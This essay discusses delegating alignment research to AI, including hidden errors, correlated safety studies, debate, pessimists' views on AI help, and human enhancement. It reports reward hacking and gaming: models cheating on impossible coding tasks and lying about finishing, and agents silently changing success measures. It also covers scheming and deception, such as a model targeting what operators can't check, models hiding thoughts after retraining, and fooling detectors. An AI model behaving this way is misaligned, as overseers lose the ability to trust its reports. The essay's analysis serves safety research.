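### Why AI errors might be harder to find

Human alignment research contains plenty of mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in research done by AI might be harder to find. The commenters on Wentworth's essay had found such reasons missing from it.

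The most convincing reason is optimisation pressure. Developers train AI on human approval, which removes only the errors that people notice. Human researchers also write to please reviewers, but they don't go through millions of adjustments for that purpose, as an AI does in training.

AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. A reviewer would easily catch that, but models can also pick up small clues about who wrote a text, so details that a reviewer would never think to check could reveal the test to the model. I am less sure about this reason than the others. Reviewers are bad at spotting errors they would have made themselves, so some of these mistakes might stand out more than human ones.

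A third reason is that AIs doing research are too much alike. A thousand copies of one model share the same weights and training, so they will probably share blind spots, whereas a thousand people would disagree about some things. The volume of work is another problem, because more papers contain more errors, hurried reviewers catch fewer of them, and the thousands of papers behind an assessment can be connected in ways nobody has noticed. Finally, a solution for superintelligence may depend on concepts or arguments that people can't follow. Yudkowsky had said something similar about plans to save the world, but Bowkis and colleagues say only that it may happen.

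Errors would also spread once agents began to choose the measures of success. At present, people usually invent a measure and agents try to score well on it. If an agent invents a measure with a hidden flaw, the flaw will affect every later study that uses the measure.

As evidence, Bowkis and colleagues cite false proofs that look compelling, reports that oversell unfinished work, and tests from spring 2026 that used impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both. These figures show that models produce false successes when the work gets hard, but they provide little evidence about undetected errors, because the researchers caught the models by already knowing that the tasks were impossible.

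### Ten studies that fail together

Treating correlated studies as independent can make a safety assessment badly wrong, even if each study is sound and its stated uncertainty is accurate.

Suppose a developer runs ten studies, each with a 20% chance of missing a scheming model. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is $0.2^{10}$, about one in ten million. Now suppose that all ten rely on one assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and that if it is false they all fail together. The chance that they all miss the scheming model becomes

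$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^{10} \approx 0.05.$$

That is one in twenty, roughly half a million times the first figure. Another ten studies based on the same assumption would not change it. The developer can lower it only by testing the assumption or finding a study that doesn't rely on it.

The developer wants to know how likely it is that a model that passed all ten studies is scheming. Suppose the developer put the chance of scheming at 20% beforehand, and an honest model always passes. After ten passes, the chance is about one in 39 million if the studies are independent, and one in 81 if they share the doubtful assumption. Even in the second case, the studies were well worth doing, since they cut the risk from 20% to a little over 1%. But a developer who believes the risk is one in 39 million will take chances that would be reckless at one in 81.

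Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume a particular theory of AI behaviour, the persona selection model. A shared assumption is fairly easy to spot when many papers state it openly. It is harder to spot connections that come from the agents' shared training, the reviewers' shared prejudices or the habits of the whole field. Three or more papers can be connected even when no two of them are. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, all the papers that assumed it couldn't will fail at once. Asking an AI to choose a few key papers would make the calculation easier, but the whole result would then depend on its choice.

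One commenter compared this to the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had priced bundles of loans using correlations from years in which house prices only rose. The mathematics was fine if those correlations held, and the commenter doubted that any improvement in aggregation would have helped, since nobody involved had much reason to question that assumption.

Another commenter disagreed, expecting less false confidence and more waste. The commenter argued that people already trust AI-written code less than human code and ask for stronger evidence that it works. They would treat AI research the same way, knowing that it contained slop but not where, so millions of AI papers would move opinion only as much as thousands of human ones. Careful readers may well behave this way, but that would still be bad for the delegation plan, which needs people to give AI research a lot of weight. The prediction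 is also less reassuring at a company that wants to release its next model, where people have a reason to read the evidence generously.

### Answers that are unsafe to test

In most fields, people can compensate for bad judgement by trying an answer and seeing what happens. Charlie Griffin, who contributed to the Institute's paper, explains why this might not work in alignment in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues there. The most direct test is often the most dangerous. For example, giving a new drug to patients is very informative, but they may die if it fails. Testing it in a dish is safe but may mislead.

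Griffin thinks AI capabilities research has an easier trade-off. A developer who wants an AI that makes money can let it trade with pretend money, then with real money, and then have it try to increase the value of a company. Each test is riskier and more informative than the one before, but even an irresponsible developer could survive several failures. Vague questions, such as whether a research idea is any good, can also be tested, because good ideas eventually raise a model's benchmark scores. (Griffin is claiming only that measuring an AI's capability is safe, not that more capable AI is safe.) The equivalent test in alignment would be to release a superintelligence that might be misaligned, watch for a catastrophe and then correct the model. A safe substitute would be to ask whether the research looks good to human reviewers, but using that as the target produces slop.

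If Griffin is right, AI will speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, and developers could fail to solve alignment in time even if it is solvable. Griffin admits there is no common unit for comparing the two speeds. What matters is whether developers know how to align a given level of capability by the time they reach it.

A commenter found it reassuring that AI progress had been continuous, with ever smaller gaps between models, and added that people also struggle to do alignment research without a measurable goal. The first point repeats Leike's case for small steps. Griffin lists that point among the underlying disagreements, along with how much we can learn about much stronger models from results on current ones.

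A second commenter asked who would check the final answer. The commenter argued that somebody has to understand the whole argument for safety, and that politicians and chief executives probably won't. The commenter compared them to the US Army officers who had to take the physicists' word that an atomic bomb wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere. Different experts might each check one part, but the commenter "wouldn't bet the world on it".

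### Whether people can learn to judge better

More training on human approval won't solve the problem, because that approval is itself unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues see two main alternatives. One is to train AI on similar tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an AI might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and so become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the new ones won't either. And to find out whether the skill has carried over, someone must be able to grade the harder task or have a theory of training good enough to predict the outcome.

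The other alternative is scalable oversight, a family of methods in which AI helps people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In debate, which Irving helped invent, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend. Irving described to 80,000 Hours how debate failed in experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, with people in place of the AI systems. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found ways to counter several dishonest tactics, but not one in which the dishonest debater built a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither debater could find. If the honest debater said there must be a mistake somewhere, the dishonest one asked where it was. Irving says there is still no good solution.

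The ten studies are also hard to judge by debate. Debate breaks a claim into steps that follow from one another, so that a judge can look at a single disputed step. But a safety assessment consists of probabilities that depend on each other, and Bowkis and colleagues don't think any existing method combines them properly.

They propose experiments on both problems. Agents could work on questions that scientists settled after the agents' training data ends, so the answers are known but the agents haven't seen them. Non-experts could judge difficult work with AI help, and experts could then grade their judgements. One team could have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team could try to find them. Agents could also condense a large body of research into a few new studies, designed so that another agent could predict the rest of the findings from them. People would then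 have less to read and fewer connections to miss.

A commenter who works on testing physical machines suggested that part of the problem is easier to measure than it looks, because engineers can list the situations that matter and count how many their tests have covered. The commenter conceded that this doesn't help when a system behaves differently because someone is testing it. Machine-checked proof also guards against bad judgement, but only for claims that can be stated in a formal language.

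The experiments are cheap compared with building a new model, and most of them could start now. But they all require somebody to know the right answer, so they can only show whether people learn to judge work that is a little beyond their own ability.

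## Which kinds of AI help pessimists accept

A pessimist who accepts some kind of AI help may mean only that it is harmless, because the AI is too weak or too narrow to do much damage. They may also mean that it is useful in bringing people closer to solving alignment. Or they may think it is so useful that developers should build stronger AI to get more of it. The delegation plan depends on all three claims. Pessimists have accepted the first two fairly often, but hardly ever the claim that developers should build stronger AI.

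### Code, searches and experiments

Wentworth has documented his own use of AI unusually well for a critic. In 2024 he reported that language models hardly helped him or his colleague David Lorell. Several people suspected that the two were bad at using them, so Wentworth and Lorell invited one of these people to watch them work. The visitor concluded that their coding problems were harder than usual. In 2025 Wentworth still felt that heavy users of language models were mostly "moving backwards" while he stayed in place.

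In March 2026, someone asked in the forum post *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* whether anyone was using AI for theoretical work on alignment. Agent foundations is the attempt to work out mathematically what an agent is and what it would mean to align one. According to one reply, evidently from Wentworth, Lorell tried to hand something to a model about once a day. The models were most useful as an improved search engine, for finding known facts relevant to the problem. Occasionally they combined several such facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. They were almost always useless for anything new, producing relevant-sounding words that didn't make sense together.

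AI help with coding improved sooner than help with theory. Wentworth wrote later in 2026 that since early that year, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had been good enough that he never needed to write the code for his interpretability experiments. He called this a qualitative jump. But he still found the agent's interpretations of results and its suggestions for what to try next mostly useless. So he designs the experiment, the agent writes the code, and he reads the graphs. The forum replies describe a similar arrangement, in which the agent quickly writes simple tests of roughly what the researchers asked for, but has mediocre taste and would do badly if left to run unattended.

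This is consistent with what Wentworth wrote in 2023 about ignorant clients, because he knows enough to judge the work. He thinks he can usually tell from a graph or table whether the code behind it is wrong. His experiments are also fairly separate, so problems in one don't carry over to the next. Another researcher with similar habits agreed, but warned that newer models are better at making a wrong result look right, for example by changing how they measure success without saying so. If that gets worse, even this modest use will require more checking than it does now.

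In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), the alignment theorist Abram Demski described a gap between how well AI helped with code and how well it helped with theory. A model might write junk code, but the code would eventually work if Demski kept pointing out the problems. Asking for help with technical alignment research felt very different. Demski therefore worried that AI would speed up capabilities work more than safety research.

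Yudkowsky and Soares don't seem to have taken a public position on coding assistants as a help to researchers. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) lists subjects that are likely to make an AI dangerous sooner if it is trained in them. Programming, computer science and AI research come first, followed by human psychology, predicting individual people, and the theories of conflict and rational choice. Someone who believed this could still use a coding agent with a clear conscience if they thought it was too weak to take over, while also thinking that nobody should have trained it.

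### Reading a model's mind

Yudkowsky and Soares most clearly accept AI help with interpretability. In chapter 11 of their book, they grant that a relatively unintelligent AI could help with it, so their main objection to strong superalignment doesn't apply here. But they don't think interpretability is a plan for changing how an AI thinks.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives an example in which the tools work and show a model thinking about which parts of its research proposal its operators are least likely to understand. It calls developers who got such a blatant signal very lucky. They would have learned not to trust that model with alignment research, but they still wouldn't know how to make a model that doesn't think this way.

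Researchers who find a worrying thought in a model could retrain it until the thought disappeared, but that might only teach the model to hide it, like the early AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. MIRI argues that AI companies usually respond to warning signs in this way. Researchers rarely understand why a model misbehaves, so they try one fix after another until the bad behaviour stops, and then carry on. If the behaviour had a deeper cause, that cause remains. If researchers understood it, they might also repair related faults, including some that hadn't yet appeared in any test.

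So the help is useful mainly as a warning, which is valuable if somebody is prepared to stop in response. It might also do more than Yudkowsky and Soares think, since mechanics and doctors generally have to find a fault before they can learn to repair it. Learning to repair AI this way would require a series of models that developers can study and repair safely, so whether it is possible depends on which side is right about small steps.

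In *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work*, Simon Lermen doubts that AI could complete even the work of interpreting models. Lermen suggests that a language model may never be able to completely interpret another of similar ability, just as people can't completely understand one another's thoughts. This is a guess, and complete understanding may not be necessary, since a person can often catch a friend in a lie without understanding everything else about them.

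### AI that knows only biology

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions even for governments or armies. "If I had infinite freedom to write laws", he wrote, he might make one exception, for AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, as long as it was not trained on text from the internet or to the level where it started talking or planning. He would drop the exception at once if it complicated the ban even slightly.

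He explained its purpose in an interview recorded the day after the article appeared. AI might speed up the biology behind human intelligence enhancement. AI would help with alignment only indirectly, by helping to produce smarter people who would then do the research. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also says that "carefully targeted" AI for biotechnology might accelerate work on enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they are very uncertain whether enhancement would work.

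One reader of the TIME article wondered whether an AI that studied living things might pick up bad habits from evolution. In a 2025 note, MIRI explains why text from the internet would be more dangerous than biology. Even ordinary biology papers mention a larger world, and they reveal enough about how their authors think to teach an AI some human psychology. MIRI therefore wouldn't train an AI directly on those papers either, and sketches a procedure with two models.

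A weak AI would read the medical literature and translate only the medical facts into a specially designed language. Developers would then train a second AI on the translated facts, so that it learned about proteins and tumours but not about people, programming or the possibility of changing its own code. They would treat every further ability as an added risk, and try to guess how large that risk was before adding the ability. They would stop at the first warning sign rather than patch the problem and continue. MIRI thinks such a project might produce cures for cancer and many diseases of old age before it had to stop. It also warns that a strong enough AI would work out much of the information left out of its training.

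By MIRI's standard, developers passed the stopping point some time ago. MIRI cites Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, as a model that already showed the warning signs routinely. The models behind the coding agents of 2026 are far more capable and trained heavily on programming. MIRI's ranking of AIs by danger is therefore quite different from a ranking by how much work people hand over to them. An AI that designed new medicines by itself would do far more of the work than one that tidied a researcher's code, but MIRI might consider the medicine-designing AI easier to make safe.

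Even so, MIRI does not recommend the project. It discusses a hypothetical international centre with a monopoly on advanced AI and instructions to back off early. Its first answer is to shut the centre down. It then admits that it can't honestly call the project impossible, and that with the right people in charge it might be "merely extremely dangerous". MIRI would trust at most ten or so people to run it. It thinks presidents and prime ministers shouldn't believe an organisation whose plan is safe only if its own favourite researchers run it, and concludes that it "would prefer not to try at all".

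Other people who want to stop general AI are much keener on narrow tools. In *Keep The Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre would prevent companies from building AI with the full range of human abilities, but would give biologists, chemists and medical researchers powerful specialised systems. He points out that some of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are already specialised and use comparatively little computing power. Nuclear physics doesn't need an AI nuclear physicist, because it already has human ones. Aguirre treats building specialised systems as ordinary engineering, whereas MIRI describes it as dancing on the edge of a cliff. They probably differ partly because Aguirre has existing tools in mind, while MIRI is imagining an AI good enough to cure cancer.

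### Cyborgs

Most of the concessions so far concern what an AI knows or how clever it is. *Cyborgism* (2023), by Nicholas Kees Dupuis and a researcher who goes by janus, is about who directs the work. Dupuis and janus shared many of MIRI's fears and were responding to OpenAI's alignment plan. They expected autonomous AI to take control of the future away from humanity unless people coordinated to prevent it. They wanted to get as much useful thinking as possible out of language models before that happened, without making it happen sooner.

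The proposal relies on base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants. In 2023 these models were poor at pursuing a goal, keeping to the point over a long document, staying in touch with the real world and behaving reliably. A company building a research assistant would try to improve all these abilities. But a dangerous autonomous agent needs them too, so Dupuis and janus thought every improvement was a step towards one. They also rejected AI that carries out an order and then waits, and AI that only answers questions, because either kind would need much the same improvements to be useful.

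One proposal is to leave the model as it is and have a person supply what it lacks. Its main example of a suitable tool is Loom, which displays a model's writing as a tree. The model writes several continuations from the same point. The researcher reads them, discards those that stray from the problem, picks a promising branch and asks for more from there. Unreliable output matters less here, because the researcher can throw away nine bad continuations and keep one surprising idea. With practice, the researcher should also learn how the model tends to respond. The result is a "cyborg", a combination of human and machine thought in which "the human is the only one steering".

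*Cyborgism* openly describes how this could fail. The evidence that the approach helps was mostly anecdotal. Its tools might help people building stronger AI as much as they help alignment researchers, which Dupuis and janus considered the weakest part of the plan. Making a tool more useful also tends to make it more autonomous. In their example, an engineer can make a missile more accurate up to a point by improving its shape and aim, but to correct for wind in flight the missile has to steer itself. Someone who had built a good tool for cyborgs would be tempted to record users' choices and train a model to make them instead.

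Some readers also questioned whether the person would be the only one steering, since a model that suggests every next thought influences where the thinking goes. Another expected that the person would slow the system down and that fully autonomous agents would eventually outcompete it.

*The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), an introduction for newcomers, mentions research on cyborgism at two training programmes for alignment researchers, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS. The project also produced Pantheon, an experimental interface for mixing a person's thoughts with a model's. But AI companies repaired the weaknesses that cyborgism's proponents had wanted to leave alone, and by 2026 their agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A researcher who wants the most useful coding tool now uses an agent, and cyborgism seems to have lost out to agents as a way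 to do alignment research. Dupuis, who still wants AI to improve human thinking, went on to co-found Mosaic Labs, which is developing a platform called Nexus to help groups discuss things better.

Wentworth's advice is almost the opposite of cyborgism. He wrote in 2026 that some uses of language models are like smartphone maps, and that others are like social media, addictive and bad for the mind. His rough rule is to avoid uses where it feels as though the model is thinking with you or for you. He is comfortable with a model that tries huge numbers of possible proofs, because a proof checker rejects the failures and nobody has to trust the model's judgement. Another researcher suggested a stricter test, whether you could defend the result alone at a whiteboard, and admitted to almost never passing it.

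These pessimists worry about different risks. Dupuis and janus feared an AI's goals, so they were happy to use a model to help them think as long as the model had no goals. Wentworth is more afraid of bad research that looks good, and a person who gets used to thinking with a model may lose the ability to notice it. On that view, an agent that writes code on its own can be safer than a brilliant conversation partner.

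In the interview after the TIME article, Yudkowsky listed some long shots for humanity. One was to train models about as capable as GPT-4 to be consistently smart, kind and charitable in conversation, and then put a billion of them on Twitter to spread sanity. He didn't seem to expect much from it, but it's an example of help he would welcome from chatbots too weak to be dangerous.

### Ideas for people to judge

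Pessimists accept much less once AI proposes the ideas. Wentworth's objection in 2026 was mostly practical, since the suggestions he got weren't good. Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't expect better suggestions to solve the problem. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they observe that when people try to solve alignment directly, their solutions usually require a much better understanding of intelligence and how to build it. Scientists have made little progress toward that understanding in seventy years. So their argument about dangerous AI also applies to an AI that could supply it.

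They also doubt that people would choose well among the ideas, and an expert who could tell good ones from bad wouldn't necessarily get to decide. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to banks that in 2025 still required passwords full of odd symbols, although the man who wrote the US guidelines recommending them had apologised in 2017. Plenty of people knew that long, memorable passwords were better, but the banks' managers didn't know whom to believe. The comparison suggests that having a few good judges on the staff isn't enough, though it is a little unfair, since alignment matters more to an AI company than passwords do to a bank.

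None of these pessimists accepts the most extensive kind of help, in which AI runs the whole research programme. Lermen compares alignment to an excavation. Many workers with shovels can dig through sand, and human-level AI could supply the workers, but if there is bedrock under the sand, no amount of human-level labour will get through it. Lermen thinks people who plan to delegate the research to AI are simply assuming that enough human-level labour will solve the problem.

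| Kind of help | Who accepts it, and how far | Who rejects or doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code, searching literature | Wentworth (2026): useful | MIRI (2025): training AI on programming makes it dangerous sooner. No clear statement from Yudkowsky or Soares on using it |
| Running experiments a person designed | Wentworth (2026): useful if he can check the results | No clear statement from Yudkowsky or Soares |
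| Interpretability | Yudkowsky and Soares (2025): some help from a fairly unintelligent AI, but no cure | Lermen: a model may never fully interpret its equal |
| Biology and medicine only | Yudkowsky (2023): a possible exception to a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025): might speed up enhancement. Aguirre (2025): useful | MIRI (2025): would prefer not to try to build a powerful one |
| Thinking partner steered by a person | Dupuis and janus (2023): useful, with base models | Wentworth (2026): usually best avoided |
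| Ideas for people to judge | Wentworth (2023): only for people who know enough to judge them | Yudkowsky and Soares (2025): people can't tell which are right. Wentworth (2026): mostly useless so far |
| Running the research programme | None of those named here | Yudkowsky, Soares, Wentworth, Dupuis, janus and Lermen |

### From useful help to stronger AI

Supporters of the delegation plan could take some encouragement from Wentworth's record. In about two years, the uses he endorsed grew from searching to most of his everyday coding and some proofs. Anyone who refuses AI help only because it isn't good enough may have to change their mind with each new model, as he did. But the fear that a capable AI would be dangerous gets stronger as models improve, so someone with that fear can welcome today's tools because they are weak and still oppose the next ones.

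Yudkowsky and Soares like human enhancement best among the kinds of AI help, but they think AI companies would have to stop before it could work. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* considers people made much cleverer than Einstein by medical technology from AI that was less intelligent than humans. It argues that they would need years or decades to align a superintelligence, so they probably couldn't do it in time if companies were racing to build one. Another critic of the delegation plan, who uses language models a lot at work, might support narrow AI for human enhancement if a treaty could allow it without large loopholes, but doesn't think the possible benefits justify letting the AI companies continue.

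## Why enhanced humans are trusted and equally able AI is not

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI as able as a good human researcher couldn't solve alignment, and that nobody could trust an AI smart enough to solve it. Yet they would gladly give the problem to people smarter than anyone alive. Like the plan to use AI, this leaves solving alignment to some future intelligence. When Yudkowsky recommended human enhancement in an online discussion, one commenter called it a worse version of OpenAI's plan.

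Joe Carlsmith raises the difficulty more gently in a footnote to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He grants that enhanced people might have human-like values by default, whereas developers would have to work out how to give such values to an AI. But he says that anyone who thinks an AI as good as the top human experts would still fail at alignment needs to explain why enhanced people would do better.

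Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to trust an enhanced person more than an equally able AI when both are well beyond today's best researchers. The simplest explanation, that enhanced people would be better than the top experts, is a fair answer to Carlsmith, but it doesn't favor the person because an AI could be better than those experts too.

### A step or two beyond Einstein

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans come "pre-aligned" because even the smartest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. They argue that an enhanced person would have much the same brain and emotions as the rest of us, so other people could still understand them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to differ from us enormously in how it thinks and what it wants, even if training has made it sound like us.

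The enhancement would also be small, taking researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann under the proposal. They would only have to be clever enough to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence deliberately, instead of training one and hoping it turns out aligned. They wouldn't have to keep their minds intact while becoming superintelligences themselves. Many of them would have years or decades to do the work.

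Above all, Yudkowsky and Soares hope for people with better judgement who, unlike the alchemists, no longer expect a clever-sounding idea to work when it won't. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they wouldn't be systematically overconfident or underconfident in unfamiliar subjects, and they would succeed whenever they expected to.

Yudkowsky doesn't think extra time could replace enhancement. The dialogue *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes his guess that, after a hundred years, a community of unenhanced alignment researchers "picks out a plausible-sounding non-solution and kills everyone". In *AGI Ruin*, he was more hopeful about what a century of work could achieve, but only if researchers had unlimited retries. Without retries, they would get only one attempt, and he thinks they would misjudge whether they were ready for it.

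When asked how enhanced people would solve alignment, Yudkowsky said they could do it however they liked. He said he had guesses, but that any group that still needed his hints should "wait and augment harder". One reader found this answer coy, but it is at least consistent, since people who could identify the right method today wouldn't need enhancement.

Trusting someone with alignment means trusting that they want to get it right and can tell whether they have. A well-meaning researcher might believe in a method that fails, and even one brilliant enough to notice might not say so.

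### Motives

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in November 2025 that greatly enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. He reasoned that humans are already known to have selfish drives for power, status and pleasure, while an AI only might turn out to have such motives. He also cited the ability of clever sociopaths to plan elaborate betrayals and the tendency of power to corrupt people.

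Developers also have far more control over an AI than over an enhanced person. They choose what it learns from. They can read its written reasoning or try to decode its internal states without it noticing, while a person would almost certainly notice a brain scanner. They can pause an AI, return it to an earlier version, run several copies through different experiments, or try to edit out concepts they dislike. Once they have one aligned AI, they can copy it, whereas each enhanced person would have to turn out well separately.

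Scientists couldn't reliably predict the character of enhanced humans from their genes. They would need to know in fine detail how genes affect character, but they mostly have correlations from existing people, and hardly any data on people as extreme as the ones they would be creating. An experiment would take about 20 years, because the children would have to grow up. It could also leave parents and governments with an awful decision. Millidge asks what anyone would do if 10% of a batch turned out to be sociopaths with an IQ of 300 who were plotting to take over. Developers can switch off or retrain an AI, but few people would accept doing anything similar to a human.

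Millidge concludes that if we can't align AI with all the tools we have, such as pausing, copying and editing it, we have no hope of aligning today's humans, let alone enhanced ones. I think this goes too far. People trust one another every day without any of these tools. The tools mostly help correct a mind that has gone wrong, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about what the mind is like to begin with. Millidge also concedes that when developers roll an AI back and retrain it until it seems aligned, they may only have taught it to fool their detector.

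The two sides also imagine different people. Millidge supposes that someone spends a trillion dollars a year, roughly the scale of spending on data centres, on enhancing children at about $100,000 each. That would produce ten million enhanced children a year, possibly with IQs in the 300s, and ordinary people would soon depend on them for most of their science and wealth. Yudkowsky and Soares want to enhance people slowly, to produce a research community slightly cleverer than von Neumann. We can't say much about what a person with an IQ of 300 would want, because nobody has met one, but von Neumann gives us some evidence about people near his level.

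A second argument from Millidge applies even to small enhancements. The values we most want an AI to have, such as fairness and care for strangers, come largely from culture and language. Language models can learn these values from text and already understand them well. Human values also haven't been very stable. Most past societies would be appalled by our values, and we judge the change to be progress by our own standards. Enhanced people's values might drift just as far.

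The point about drift seems right to me, but the point about language is weaker, because someone can understand kindness without being kind, as a con man does. In one online exchange on enhancement, a defender replied that a language model's good outputs tell us little about whether anything inside it cares about people, whereas humans do care at least somewhat and would probably keep caring if their brains weren't changed too radically. Another defender guessed that 99% of people are either kind or at worst indifferent, and that even indifferent people would be far less dangerous than a superintelligence. A critic responded by citing the wars and genocides of the twentieth century.

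Yudkowsky and Soares take seriously the danger that enhanced researchers would grab power, but they think it could be managed if the researchers were visibly altruistic to begin with, their intelligence rose slowly, and they worked in an institution with good incentives. Their resource page for biologists, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that humans have some chance of telling which people are actually kind and which are somewhat sociopathic. This is easier with adults, who have had time to show what they are like, than with embryos. Someone could wait for enhanced children to grow up and hire only the kind ones, but the unkind ones would still exist and be just as intelligent.

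At equal ability, though, a bad person could do less damage than a bad AI, because a person thinks at human speed, sleeps and can't make copies of themselves. A thousand enhanced people would also vary in character. Millidge counts this as a problem because each of them might go wrong, but it also means that they might not all go wrong together, and that some might report the others. If a thousand copies of one AI have bad goals, they all have the same bad goals. So there is good reason to trust the person's motives more, as long as the person is still fairly close to the people we know.

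### Judgement

Being human is not an advantage, at least at first, because the complaint about alchemists was about humans. Yudkowsky and Soares are betting that slightly smarter humans would get past the problem.

The history of genius gives only modest support to the bet on enhanced humans. Einstein spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory that never worked, and Isaac Newton practiced alchemy. People somewhat smarter than Einstein and Newton might avoid such mistakes, but they might also be better at defending the mistakes they do make.

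Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as TsviBT, admits in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, especially when their jobs depend on those beliefs. (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, or enhancement.) But he thinks deeper understanding makes this harder. If a stranger tries to prick you with a needle that has just been in someone with HIV, you recoil at once because you understand what the virus could do, even though it is invisible and rather abstract. Smarter AI researchers might feel the same way about superintelligence. This could well make them more careful, but it is easier to recognise a danger than a subtle flaw in your own plan for avoiding it.

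Nothing in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument limits good judgement to brains, so an AI that was also a step or two beyond Einstein might know which alignment proposals would fail. On their view, we still couldn't trust it to tell us, so the worry is again about its motives.

The best reason to expect worse judgement from the AI is that its training rewards bad work whenever that work convinces people. People wouldn't select embryos for the ability to impress reviewers, but they might select for IQ, which is also only a proxy for what the plan needs. In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), Benson-Tilsen expects wisdom, sanity and philosophical insight to be even harder to raise than intelligence. He proposes making enhancement widely available, so that some of the many clever people will happen to be wise as well.

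Someone must then identify which enhanced researchers are wise, which is the problem Wentworth's ignorant client faces. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a whole body of research among the tasks that are hard to supervise. It involves deciding which lines of work deserve money and people, and whether the field is covering enough ground. Institutions could test enhanced researchers on problems with known answers, but would then have to assume that those who did well would also be right about superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues distrust the same assumption about AI. The assumption is a bit safer for humans because we have long experience of how human competence carries over from one subject to another, and people with different upbringings probably share fewer blind spots than copies of one model.

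The plan's defenders can offer Carlsmith an explanation of why enhanced people would succeed, but what they say about judgement is mostly hope. Nobody knows whether people would stop fooling themselves about alignment at a level of intelligence just above Einstein's, far above it, or beyond what any human brain can reach.

### Benson-Tilsen's case, and the harms he admits

Benson-Tilsen relies less on a particular team of geniuses. He argues that a cleverer humanity would be less likely to destroy itself, whoever the clever people turned out to be. His first reason is that Yudkowsky thinks so, which means we shouldn't treat their views as independent evidence.

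Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument uses the reversal test, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for judging enhancements. Someone who thinks that raising something would be bad, and that lowering it would be bad too, has to believe that the present level happens to be about the best one. Benson-Tilsen says that making many people less smart would not lower the risk from AI. He thinks it very unlikely that humanity has exactly the right amount of intelligence, so more would probably help, though he says this isn't really a proof.

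A sceptic could answer yes to his first question. Brilliant engineers are building the systems that frighten him, and a world with fewer such engineers would build superintelligence later, though that might be a terrible way to delay it.

His better argument is that doing good takes more ideas than doing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but curing the patient requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. People trying to make AI more powerful can also learn from repeated failures, whereas people trying to align a superintelligence may get only one attempt. Extra brainpower should therefore help alignment more than it helps work on making AI more powerful. This is plausible if both kinds of work get similar shares of the enhanced humans, but it could easily be wrong if AI companies hired nearly all of them.

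Benson-Tilsen grants that many of the enhanced people might make AI more powerful, and that a small group might capture the technology and use it to escape everyone else's rules. He replies to the first worry that society already steers smart people into dangerous work, and that fixing this is a hard problem that needs more brainpower. He also hopes that if many obviously smarter people warned against superintelligence, building it would become embarrassing. This assumes that the smarter people would agree with him. To prevent capture, he wants enhancement to be available to everyone, so that the majority gains as much as anyone who might threaten it.

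"We need more brainpower" can answer almost any objection, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. Benson-Tilsen himself described a similar trap in *Downside risks of genomic selection* (2022), where people can defeat each counterargument separately by repeating all their own arguments, without ever considering the counterarguments together. In March 2026, in *New cause area: human intelligence amplification*, he still thought enhancement would probably reduce the risk but said he wasn't sure, and referred readers to a second part of his essay on why it might hurt.

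A commenter there raised a danger that has little to do with AI. Throughout history, people who thought other groups genetically inferior have treated them horribly, and inventors don't control how society uses their technology. If Bulgarians enhanced their children and Romanians banned the practice, the commenter expected Bulgarians to start looking down on Romanians. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would vary so much that no clear line would separate them from other children. He also said the technology should be cheap and legal for everyone, though no one can promise that it would be.

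### What embryo selection could add

The best-known method starts with ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A clinic tests several embryos, uses a genetic predictor to estimate the future IQ of each, and implants the one with the highest estimate. The expected gain is

$$G = m_n \times s,$$

where $m_n$ is the average value of the best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve, counted in standard deviations, and $s$ is the spread of the predictor among siblings. For ten embryos, $m_n$ is 1.54.

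Current predictors explain less than 20% of the variation in IQ. I will use the full 20%, which flatters the method. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and siblings differ less than strangers, with about half the genetic variance. That gives

$$s = 15 \times \sqrt{0.20} \times \sqrt{0.5} \approx 4.7,$$

and a gain of $1.54 \times 4.7$, or about 7 points. The real gain would be smaller, partly because some of what a predictor picks up reflects differences between families, which don't help to choose between siblings.

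More embryos don't help much. The best of a hundred would gain about 12 IQ points and the best of a thousand about 15. Even a predictor that captured all the genetic variation in IQ would only double the gain from ten embryos, to about 15 points, and that assumes genes explain 80% of the variation in IQ, which is a high estimate.

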